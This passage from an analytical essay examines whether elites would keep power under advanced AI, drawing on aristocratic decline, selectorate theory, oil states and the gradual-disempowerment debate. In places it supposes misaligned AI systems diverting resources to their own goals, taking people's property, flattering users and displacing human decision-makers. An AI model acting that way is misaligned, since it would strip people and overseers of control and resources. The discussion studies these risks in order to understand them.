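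Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024) tests this against probate records, which show the value of people's estates at death. They found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers they identified as having died in that period. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but peers' average estates grew in real terms. Estates began to decline with peers who inherited their titles from about 1922 onwards. Bond and Morton's earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates the serious decline later, from the Second World War. It finds that newly ennobled businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed families, had masked a fall between the wars.

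Peers' wealth fell mainly because they were rich in a century of war and high taxes. The top 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Inheritance tax fits the timing better than wheat does. Its top rate rose from 8% in 1894 to 20% by 1910, 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950, and peers who inherited after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 money, than those who had inherited before it. But once Bond and Morton account for the falling wealth of the rich as a whole, neither land prices nor the tax rate when peers inherited helps to explain what they left. The rate when they died still helps in most versions of the analysis, probably because it encouraged them to hide or give away their wealth. Even so, the median peer left more than £1 million, also in 2018 money, in every decade.

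Bond and Morton's evidence has a large gap because, for consistency, they leave out land that family settlements tied up for the next heir, which included many of the great estates. Probate records also miss gifts and many trusts, and some of the peers without a record may have died with too little to need one. The data therefore show that peers' personal money survived the farming slump, but not whether their estates did. Bond and Morton's conclusion that peers must have moved into shares and other assets early on is plausible, but the records don't list what anyone owned.

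Extending the vote weakened the British aristocracy less than one might expect, at least at first. The Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many unskilled workers in the towns. Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014), in *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, used the sudden jump in the number of voters to separate the Act's effect from other differences between constituencies, and found that it did not change the aristocracy's role in politics. Aristocrats were still a majority in cabinets until about 1906. The House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911, after it had rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. In 1999, Parliament removed hundreds of hereditary peers from the Lords. About 92 stayed on under a supposedly temporary compromise (Cowan, 2026, *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*), which Parliament ended on 29 April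 2026.

| | At their height | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in the Commons (nobility and gentry) | 60% in 1880 | Barely 10% between the wars |
| Cabinets | A majority until about 1906 | A minority |
| House of Lords | Could veto any law until 1911 | No hereditary seats since April 2026 |
| Average estate a peer left, in today's money | Over £20 million in the early twentieth century | About £5 million, then a recovery from the 1980s |

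The figures for average estates come from Bond and Morton's article in The Conversation summarising their work. Estates recovered to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the size of the economy.

The British case supports Millidge on power and dilution. Landowners lost their dominance to people with newer kinds of wealth without being overthrown, but this happened slowly, and they still held most of the Commons a century after the first cotton mills. The case is weaker evidence that old owners can't move into new kinds of capital, because the peers did about as well as other rich people, and many of the newly rich joined them by acquiring titles. A ten-year transition would leave owners far less time to move their money, which favours Millidge's argument. It would also leave less time for voters and tax collectors to act, and they did most of the measurable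 damage to the peers.

### Who would own what the old owners lost?

Other people overtook Britain's landowners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, bases an economic objection on this. AI may stop people from earning wages, but someone still owns the machines. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to people, and whatever today's owners fail to capture goes to founders, early investors or governments. The dilution argument then predicts only that some human owners will replace others.

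The same objection weakens other parts of Millidge's case. A landowner in 1800 could not easily tell which mill would succeed, but an owner with a capable and honest AI adviser would know as much as anyone about which businesses would succeed. The founders could also be AI systems, owned by whoever had paid for them. Trammell and Patel point out that new entrepreneurs have regularly broken up old fortunes, and that this would stop once the entrepreneurs were themselves capital that families could pass down.

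Davidson thinks people would stay ahead even if AI systems received wages. Suppose an AI system earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Its owner, or anyone else with access to the software, can start more copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $2. The AI then spends all its wages on the computing power it needs to run and has nothing left to save. Copying holds down human wages in much the same way. Governments could also tax any AI earnings above running costs at more than 50% and give the money to people.

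Jan Kulveit, who led the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property and tax depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages would rely on the state far more than they do now. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't decide what taxes to collect or how to spend them, as early kings could. Another of Davidson's critics objected to the argument about wages, pointing out that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the profit and build lasting advantages. An AI system with a large network of customers might do the same.

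For AI systems to end up with most of the wealth, several things would have to happen together:

- The law would have to let them own property, either directly or through companies and trusts that no person controlled.
- Some of them would have to earn more than it cost to run them, despite competition from copies.
- They would have to keep the surplus for themselves, because their makers had failed to align them or had chosen to let them pursue their own goals.
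- Governments would have to leave them with it.

Each of these is possible, but Davidson sees no reason why competition alone would produce the first, since an owner can let an AI system run a business unsupervised and still collect the profit. He takes misalignment more seriously. If AI systems made most business decisions and served their owners badly, the money could go elsewhere, leaving shareholders disempowered even though they still owned their shares. Owners therefore depend heavily on alignment, as does everyone who expects to live on dividends.

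In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it basic maths. He disputes premises that they mostly leave unstated, including that people go on owning nearly all the capital, that they stay able to make sensible decisions about it, and that property rights hold however large the fortunes get. Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows if capital drives growth, so his objections don't refute their essay, but they are a reason not to read it as a forecast that today's rich will be safe.

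Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would end up with the capital if the law let them own any, since the best returns would go to AI systems that someone had told to seek them. This argument is incomplete because it holds only if the AI systems keep the returns, and an AI system that earns them for its owner makes the owner rich. His stronger point is that if AI systems can't own anything, they will find it hard to buy, sell and sign contracts, so businesses will have practical reasons to ask for a change in the law. He notes an existing proposal to give AI systems property so that they have a stake in the legal system.

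He also doubts that human owners would keep their property if AI systems gained power of their own. Groups with great wealth but little power have often lost that wealth, and he thinks AI systems could agree to respect one another's property while taking people's. In that case, a large fortune would make its owner a target. It would protect the owner against falling wages and, with good advice, against new competitors, but not against whoever controlled the courts and police.

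## Would rulers still need the other elites?

Rulers protect the property of the rich, and so far they have needed other powerful people's help to do so. A king needs officers who give orders, soldiers who obey them, officials who hand over the taxes they collect and, usually, merchants or bankers who lend. If AI could do the work of officials, soldiers, managers and investors, the ruler would need these people less, while they would depend on the ruler as much as before.

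### What a ruler has to pay

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) uses selectorate theory to explain how rulers stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. The selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope when Richard I of England died in 1199. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Saddam needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. A democratic leader needs the support of a large fraction of the voters.

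A ruler can reward supporters with public goods, such as roads and clinics, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as contracts and permission to take bribes. Suppose a country has a million adults and its ruler has $1 billion a year to spend. Spending it on roads and clinics gives each adult benefits worth $3,000. If the ruler needs 500,000 supporters, sharing out the cash would give them only $2,000 each, so they prefer roads and clinics. If the ruler needs only 1,000 supporters, sharing out the cash gives them $1 million each, so the ruler pays them instead of building roads and clinics.

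The ruler does not have to hand over the whole budget, because supporters can't fully trust a rival. A rival can promise them everything in the treasury, but may drop them after taking power. Suppose supporters look three years ahead. The rival would share out the full $1 billion in the first year, then match what the old ruler paid, but only to the supporters he kept. If a defector's chance of being one of them is the coalition divided by the selectorate, the ruler must pay out at least

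revenue ÷ (3 − 2 × coalition ÷ selectorate)

The table gives the results when the ruler pays in cash alone.

| Coalition | Selectorate | Defector's chance of staying in favour | Ruler's yearly payout | Each supporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% | $500 million | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | $500 million | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $334 million | $334,000 |
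| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | $333 million | $33 million |

A ruler pays least when the coalition is small and easy to replace. But cutting it from 1,000 people to ten saves almost nothing, because a rival could offer those ten the same total bribe, so the ruler must pay each of them about a hundred times as much. Only a ruler who needs no supporters can stop paying. If AI replaced most of a ruler's supporters, the few who remained might do extremely well until the ruler could replace them too.

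In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory against how long national leaders stay in office. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, the risk of losing power after five years is less than a sixth of what it was in their first month, while for those with the largest coalitions it barely changes. Non-tax revenue doesn't depend on citizens' work, and an increase in it worth 10% of GDP roughly halves the risk for a small-coalition leader but makes no clear difference for a large-coalition one. Their explanation is that a ruler who lives on taxes loses revenue by banning newspapers and meetings, because these also help people do business, while a ruler with oil money can ban them and lose little revenue.

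The evidence is weaker for oil alone, where the same increase cuts the risk by about 20%, and the effect is no longer statistically significant once foreign aid is included. The measure of coalition size is also crude, because it adds up the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the regime is military and whether parties compete, rather than counting supporters. We can't learn from the data what a ruler with almost no coalition would do, because there has never been one.

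### Officials and soldiers who never refuse

Large undertakings, including running a state, have always required the cooperation of many people. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on people who can abandon or overthrow them, and that AI obedient to the dictator could end this dependence.

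Soldiers' refusals have often mattered most. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow failed partly because the commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An army of machines that followed its owner's orders would have stormed it.

Rulers also accept worse government in exchange for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that dictators often give jobs that need competence to loyalists, and restrict the media although this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. A ruler who fears a plot prefers mediocre officials, because capable ones might join it. If alignment worked, an AI official could be both capable and loyal, and the ruler would no longer have to choose between the two.

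*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites gave ordinary people a share of power. Most European countries passed universal suffrage around the time of major wars, when governments needed mass armies and higher taxes. Industrial employers later needed educated workers. Von Knebel gives less weight to the fear of an armed population, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Automation could weaken the better-supported reasons for sharing power, both with the public and with colonels, engineers and bankers. However, the people who maintain and direct the AI might become more important than any minister.

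### Titles that the state can rewrite

The writer Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, applies this reasoning to the rich. He assumes that AI can do all work at least as well as people and more cheaply. Society then has three layers, from bottom to top: machines that do the work, a small group of people who own the companies, and a state that enforces the law. The old aristocracy supplied army officers and governed the country, but these owners would not produce, fight or govern. They would hold legal titles to a share of the profits, worth only what the state allowed.

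Borretti expects the conflict between the state and business owners to come with a war. In his scenario, the state wants factories and aircraft, the owners go to court, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of a missile company, and the AI system running it keeps making missiles. Today, seizing property frightens managers, scientists and investors, who then work less or leave. He argues that machines would work just as well whoever owned them, so the state would lose nothing.

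Suppose a hundred firms each earn $10 billion a year and pay 30% of it in tax. A government that seizes one of them collects $10 billion a year from it instead of $3 billion, a gain of $7 billion. The other 99 pay $297 billion in tax. If the seizure scares their owners into investing less, and profits at those firms fall by more than about 2.4%, the government ends up poorer. Borretti claims that with full automation, profits would not fall at all.

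Borretti is probably right about existing factories, but less clearly right about new ones. As long as private investors decide how much to spend on the next data centre, they will avoid a country that has just robbed other investors. The state could hand that decision to its own AI systems, but it would still need chips and machinery from abroad, and foreign suppliers may worry that they will be robbed too. Borretti accepts that an economy in which people still had productive roles might outperform a purely automated one.

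His argument also doesn't explain why a state would turn on the owners outside wartime. If it wanted their money, it could raise their taxes, and owners who are useless to a ruler aren't necessarily a threat. He says his real disagreement with his critics is over how much political power the rich have. Cases in which governments have turned on rich people are the best evidence on that.

### When governments turned on the rich

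In October 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. His oil company, Yukos, produced about a fifth of Russia's oil. The government issued it enormous tax bills and auctioned off its main subsidiary to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. Russia's oil output kept growing, but growth slowed from about 9% in 2004 to around 2% in 2005, partly because of higher taxes. The other tycoons mostly kept their companies and stayed out of politics.

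In November 2017 Saudi Arabia detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, in what it called a campaign against corruption. The government said it recovered more than $100 billion in settlements, though outsiders doubt it collected nearly that much. One detainee, Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, had commanded the National Guard until that day. Dismissing him mattered more than taking money, because he was a rival with soldiers. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the best-known investor among the detainees, went home after nearly three months and remained a billionaire.

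In China, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from listing its shares in what would have been the largest share sale in history up to then. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant, though he stayed very rich. The crackdown on technology companies helped wipe more than $1 trillion off their value, and the government later tried to win investors back. President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025.

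These cases support Borretti's claim about power. None of the rich men could resist for long, and nobody rose up to defend them. But all three governments had political reasons to act, and they left most other owners alone. China's change of tone also fits his explanation of what restrains governments now, since Beijing still needed entrepreneurs to invest and hire, a need that full automation would remove.

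Property owners have also won clashes with the state, including in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The owners sued, as they do in Borretti's story, but in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three and the government returned the mills. The war did not threaten the country's survival, so it wasn't quite the kind of emergency Borretti has in mind. The ruling also worked because officials and soldiers accepted it, which machines built to obey only the president might not do.

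Owners have done especially well when they were part of the winning coalition. In 1833 the British Parliament, many of whose members had ties to slave ownership, abolished slavery in most of the empire. It paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Japan's samurai are a better guide to what happens when a ruling class is no longer needed. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions them as a group made redundant by technology, since conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat the best swordsmen in the world. The new government that took power in 1868 introduced conscription in 1873. Three years later it replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends, which took up roughly a third of its spending, with bonds worth much less. The conscript army defeated a samurai revolt in 1877.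 Yet samurai had led the new government from the start, and many others became officials, policemen and teachers, careers that automation would also close.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue more broadly in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments look after people because people provide taxes and profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, schools, hospitals and unemployment benefit would no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine add that competition between countries, which already makes capital hard to tax, would also discourage a UBI.

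Drago and Laine's model is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many such countries are rentier states, which fund themselves mainly from a resource rather than from taxes on their people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil supplies about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Corporate income tax brings in only around 12% in the average OECD country, so most rich countries are not close to relying on company profits.

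The share of revenue is a poor predictor of how people live, though. Norway and Congo have similar shares, but almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses the same analogy to argue for taxing AI, makes the badly outdated claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

Oman is the best-known counterexample. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child death rate fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money.

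Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share oil money when a credible threat of revolt forces them to. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and built clinics and schools while his army fought it. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from AI-funded rulers, who could go back on their concessions, spot plots early and defeat uprisings with cheap drones. Their objection seems fair, since a ruler who doesn't fear revolt has no reason to share money to prevent one.

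### How long Gulf elites have lasted

The history of the oil states is more encouraging for elites than the phrase "resource curse" suggests. Kulveit and colleagues observe that oil money makes a state more independent of its citizens while helping it keep the army and the upper classes loyal. The ruling families of all six Gulf monarchies were in power before anyone found oil there, and they still are. For the United Arab Emirates, the table shows Abu Dhabi, its largest and richest member.

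| | Ruling family in power since | Oil found | Last time relatives or parliament replaced a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 1740s | 1960s | 1970 |
| Kuwait | 1750s | 1938 | 2006 |
| Bahrain | 1783 | 1932 | Not since oil |
| Abu Dhabi | 1790s | 1958 | 1966 |
| Qatar | Mid-1800s | About 1940 | 1995 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1932, or 1902 in Riyadh | 1938 | 1964 |

Individual rulers have been much less safe than their families. In Oman and Qatar, sons overthrew their fathers. This fits selectorate theory, because the relatives were the winning coalition. In a 1999 study, the political scientist Michael Herb found that Middle Eastern monarchies survived where the ruling family held the most important ministries, and that kings who kept their relatives out of government tended to fall. Oil alone was not enough to keep a monarchy in power. Iraq, Libya and Iran had oil too, but revolutions or coups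 ended their monarchies in 1958, 1969 and 1979.

Kuwait's merchants are the closest precedent for today's owners. Before oil, the ruler relied largely on customs duties and merchants' loans, and in 1938 leading merchants pressed him into accepting an elected council. He dissolved it within months. After the Second World War, oil revenue meant that the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that the merchants gave up their claim to a say in government, and in return the state let them keep their wealth and made them richer through contracts, import licences and generous payments for land.

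The Gulf states are also a rough example of a society in which citizens do little of the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of residents in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They hold most private-sector jobs, cannot vote and can lose their right to stay. Many citizens have well-paid government posts and receive subsidised housing and free healthcare. If machines took over the migrants' jobs, citizens' lives might change little. But Gulf rulers still want their citizens' loyalty. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and sent troops to help Bahrain's monarchy put down protests.

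Norway did better because it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in 1969, so its governments already answered to a large coalition. They put the oil revenue into a public fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Norway's case fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that such income doesn't help large-coalition leaders stay in office. Most of today's leading AI countries, apart from China, would also start as democracies. But no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work, and Norway is an imperfect precedent because most Norwegians have jobs and most of the state's revenue doesn't come from oil.

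The oil analogy is therefore a better warning to the public than to elites. In the worst-run oil states, ordinary people do badly while generals, ministers and the president's relatives do very well, because the ruler still needs them to hold the country. AI could remove that need, in which case the oil states would no longer be a precedent.

### Who would stop it?

Carvalho describes an extreme outcome that he calls a tail risk. Governments that badly need growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies take over much of the rest of the economy. Because their technology matters so much to national security, they become part of the security state, and a handful of people end up controlling both the companies and the security state. Like Drago and Laine, Carvalho thinks those in charge would have no reason to keep paying for public education or to support a UBI. He leaves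 open whether the government or the companies would have more power. A government could absorb the companies, but a company that supplied AI to everyone could threaten to cut a government off.

Hadshar worries that a few people could come to make all the important decisions in the world. She says this might happen if a group takes control of existing institutions, becomes so rich that it can ignore them, or benefits as everyone else loses track of what is going on. In an interview with Qureshi, she described a version in which elections continue, parties compete over who offers the most generous state payments, and voters are content, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. She treats all this as a risk, and says power could well stay spread out by default, for instance if AI progress slows or several companies keep pace with one another.

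Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful now. A billionaire, a senator and the head of the second-best AI company all have something to defend, and the means to defend it. Stalin's colleagues had the same kind of interest in 1953. Within months of his death they joined forces against Lavrentiy Beria, the feared head of the security police, but they relied on generals to arrest him.

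Resistance could fail even if nobody wanted the result. Hadshar thinks events may move too fast, and that people may rely for advice on AI systems built by the companies they need to watch. Overconfidence could be as damaging. Suppose ten equally powerful people can join a contest that gives one of them supreme power, worth three times what each has now, and leaves the other nine with nothing. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the contest is worth only 0.3 times what each has now, and all ten should refuse. If each believes he has an even chance, the contest seems to be worth 1.5 times what he has, and all ten join. The German conservatives who thought they could control Hitler made this kind of mistake.

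In a 2022 Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued that when a ruler keeps paying supporters more than necessary, a purge may be coming, and that supporters who expect one may plot a coup to avoid it. Officers who watched a ruler build their replacements would have the same reason to act early, while they could still refuse orders. A careful ruler would replace them a few at a time and pay the rest well. Owners and professionals would also need to act early, since they can bargain for legal protection only while someone still needs them.

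The protections themselves can shift power from one small group to another. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which could stop a company from taking over but make it easier for officials to do so. She suggests giving several branches of government, including Congress, access to the best AI systems, so that no group has much better AI than the others.

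## Could rulers and the heads of AI companies lose control as well?

If AI made most of the elite unnecessary, the few people left in charge would depend on it for nearly everything they did. Some writers conclude that these people would lose control too, without a rebellion or any AI system deliberately seizing power, and that no human group would then be in charge. This is the most extreme version of the claim that elites would lose power along with everyone else, and the hardest to test, because every society so far has run on human work.

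### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
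3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some of these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and organisations that use AI will collect those rewards more effectively.
5. The three systems affect one another, so damage spreads. Money buys political influence, for example, and political influence makes more money.
6. If all three drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even lose the means to stay alive.

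Competition drives most of this loss of control. A company whose managers check every decision falls behind a rival whose AI systems invest, hire and choose suppliers on their own. A government that relies on human officials and officers likewise falls behind one that automates, so managers and ministers go along with the change even though they may regret it. The change is also hard to reverse. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, firms stop training for it and students stop learning it, so after some years there may be nobody left who could take the work back.

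Rulers and the heads of AI companies could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. The seven firms each gained from their own layoffs but lost when all of them cut jobs, and perfectly obedient AI advisers would not have prevented this. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

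Healthy institutions may correct failing ones, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but failing institutions can also influence healthy ones. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Attempts to fix one weakness can also create another. A UBI paid from AI profits, for example, would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

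In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the same links could not keep all three systems healthy, since they start out in fairly good shape. Kulveit and colleagues show that damage can spread from one system to another, but they don't show that it would spread faster than people could repair it.

Their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment looks different in each system.

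| | Relative: people live well but lose influence | Absolute: people struggle to live or to act freely |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI systems make most decisions, and much of what the economy produces is for their own operations | AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | People have more art and company than ever, but AI systems produce most of it | Ideologies that harm people spread without needing human believers |
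| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians follow AI advice they can't check | Nobody can understand the laws, and the government treats people as a threat |

Rulers would most likely suffer the relative kind of loss of control. A president could keep the residence, the motorcade and the power to sign laws while AI systems wrote the laws and explained what they meant.

### War and slow decision-makers

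Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* reaches the same conclusion through war. In his story, once the state has seized the owners' shares, only those who command the state still matter, and they are its slowest part. They know a fraction of what the AI systems know, and they have to sleep. If another country attacked at night, an AI system could organise the counter-attack before anyone had woken the leaders. States whose leaders took themselves out of decisions would have an advantage, much as an army with radios has an advantage over one that relies on bicycle messengers. Eventually the AI systems would give the leaders a report and a list of options, already knowing how they would respond, and the leaders' role would be ceremonial.

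Borretti doubts that a government in which people and AI shared decisions would beat one run by AI alone. Open societies have often beaten dictatorships, but he says those contests were all between humans, who are much alike, and that a democracy of dolphins would still lose to a human dictatorship. He also doesn't think alignment would keep people in control, because people who can't resist the machines have given up control even if the machines treat them kindly.

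The argument is convincing where seconds matter, as in missile defence or drone combat, but much less so for decisions such as whether to start a war or accept a ceasefire. Leaders have also found ways to reduce the need for speed. A nuclear attack could leave a president only minutes to respond, but the United States and Russia keep some of their warheads on submarines that would probably survive it, so a president could wait and still retaliate. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not a treaty, but it shows both leaders trying to keep that decision for themselves.

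Drones have no equivalent of the submarines. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Dario Amodei argued in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. He has since pointed out, in a statement reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, that Anthropic refused to allow its existing models in such weapons despite legal sanctions. So one company can refuse for a while, but its chief executive accepts that an enemy's choices might one day determine whether these weapons are used.

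### A few dozen people who could see it coming

Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, for much the same reasons as in the intelligence curse, but he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose theirs. The United States and China lead in AI, each with a small number of companies, so a few dozen people might control everything that matters. If researchers had solved alignment, each of these people could ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant where events were heading. They would learn that they were about to lose power and have every reason to prevent it.

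Davidson thinks rulers and the heads of AI companies could cooperate, because there are few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly. Even if they failed to cooperate, they could wait out a fierce contest in a bunker and then take control of whatever their AI delegates had won. Because any loss of control would be gradual, he would leave most of the work on the problem until it begins, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the ability to correct course would be among the first things lost.

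Davidson guesses, in rough notes from a couple of days' work, that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment. But misaligned AI could remove rulers too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that concentration of power and a misalignment disaster each have a 10% chance, and that everyone losing power despite solved alignment has a 1% chance. If a misalignment disaster would topple the rulers, they have an 11% chance of losing control, slightly more than the chance that a few of them end up with everything.

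### Davidson's case against his own view

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing story in which nobody stays in charge. It has far more players, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they spend some of the resources they manage on worthless goals of their own. People who give them more freedom still increase their own share of human wealth, even as humanity's share of all wealth shrinks.

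People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some say AI systems have a right to their own projects, and others stop caring about what happens in 20 years. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. By the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that keep more than 99% of the value for themselves.

The elites in this story number in the hundreds, and some refuse on principle to deal with others. They don't expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to act. They also can't verify each other's promises. Before an American AI system could trust a Chinese one to keep a treaty, it would have to inspect all the code and training data behind the Chinese system. China would not allow that without proof that the American system would keep its secrets, which would require inspecting the American system first.

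In another version, companies know how to make AI truthful but choose not to, because honest models embarrass their makers and annoy their users. The companies fool themselves as well, so even their owners have no honest adviser. A minority of people might still use truthful AI, but they would hold less than 1% of the world's wealth and could be outvoted on how to use the rest.

Davidson found this second version more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that events would go that far in either version. Companies have to make AI accurate wherever users can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Their employees would also want truthful AI to use themselves. Radical cultural change often comes from older generations dying off, which would not happen if people lived much longer. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that old people's influence mostly fades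 well before they die, as they leave their jobs and lose touch, and that the paper predicts a similar loss of influence for almost everyone.

### How strong is the competition?

The conditions under which rulers would keep a bargain can be worked out with a standard model from game theory. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 a year if both hold back from handing decisions to AI. If one secretly breaks the deal, that leader gets 5 in the first year, and after that both race and get 1 a year. Keeping the deal pays if

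weight on next year ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

where the weight is how much next year counts compared with this one, including the chance that there is a next year to bargain over. Leaders who expect to face each other for decades have a weight close to 1, so Davidson would be right about them. But if there were a 60% chance each year that the contest ended for good, the weight could be at most 0.4 and the deal would collapse. The same people could therefore cooperate over trade and fail to cooperate over a race that one side might win outright.

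One co-author replied, in effect, that leaders give little weight to the long term. They may, for example, agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleases. Each person who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others, who must hold power in the short term to have any in the long term. Rivals may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, since there is no obviously fair split. Others asked why honest AI would change much when political leaders already choose bad advisers.

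Davidson objected that a ruler with aligned AI could hand over control to a system that represented the ruler's own interests, so the bargain must depend on misalignment. The co-author disagreed, but said his main worry was that safe AI might be slower or weaker than unsafe AI. In that case, competitors would use the unsafe kind even if everyone knew how to make the safe kind.

So far the leaders of AI companies have behaved as both sides would predict. They see the danger and discuss it openly, which supports Davidson. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once the stakes sink in. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals and outside bodies to impose restraint,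 which is close to what the co-author described.

Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, but it is little evidence of whether one could stop for a year.

Governments are further from agreement. On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from criminals and hostile groups. President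 Trump, whose country has more of the leading AI companies, had already dismissed such guardrails in September, writing that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president. Both leaders want people to stay in charge, but they disagree about whether that takes international cooperation.

### How good would alignment have to be?

The few dozen people Davidson describes are safe only if their advisers are honest and obedient. Kulveit replied that ordinary alignment would not be enough, because people could still lose power even if an AI system did what its developer wanted and handled conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson said that if alignment were that good, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so they disagree partly about what such alignment would achieve.

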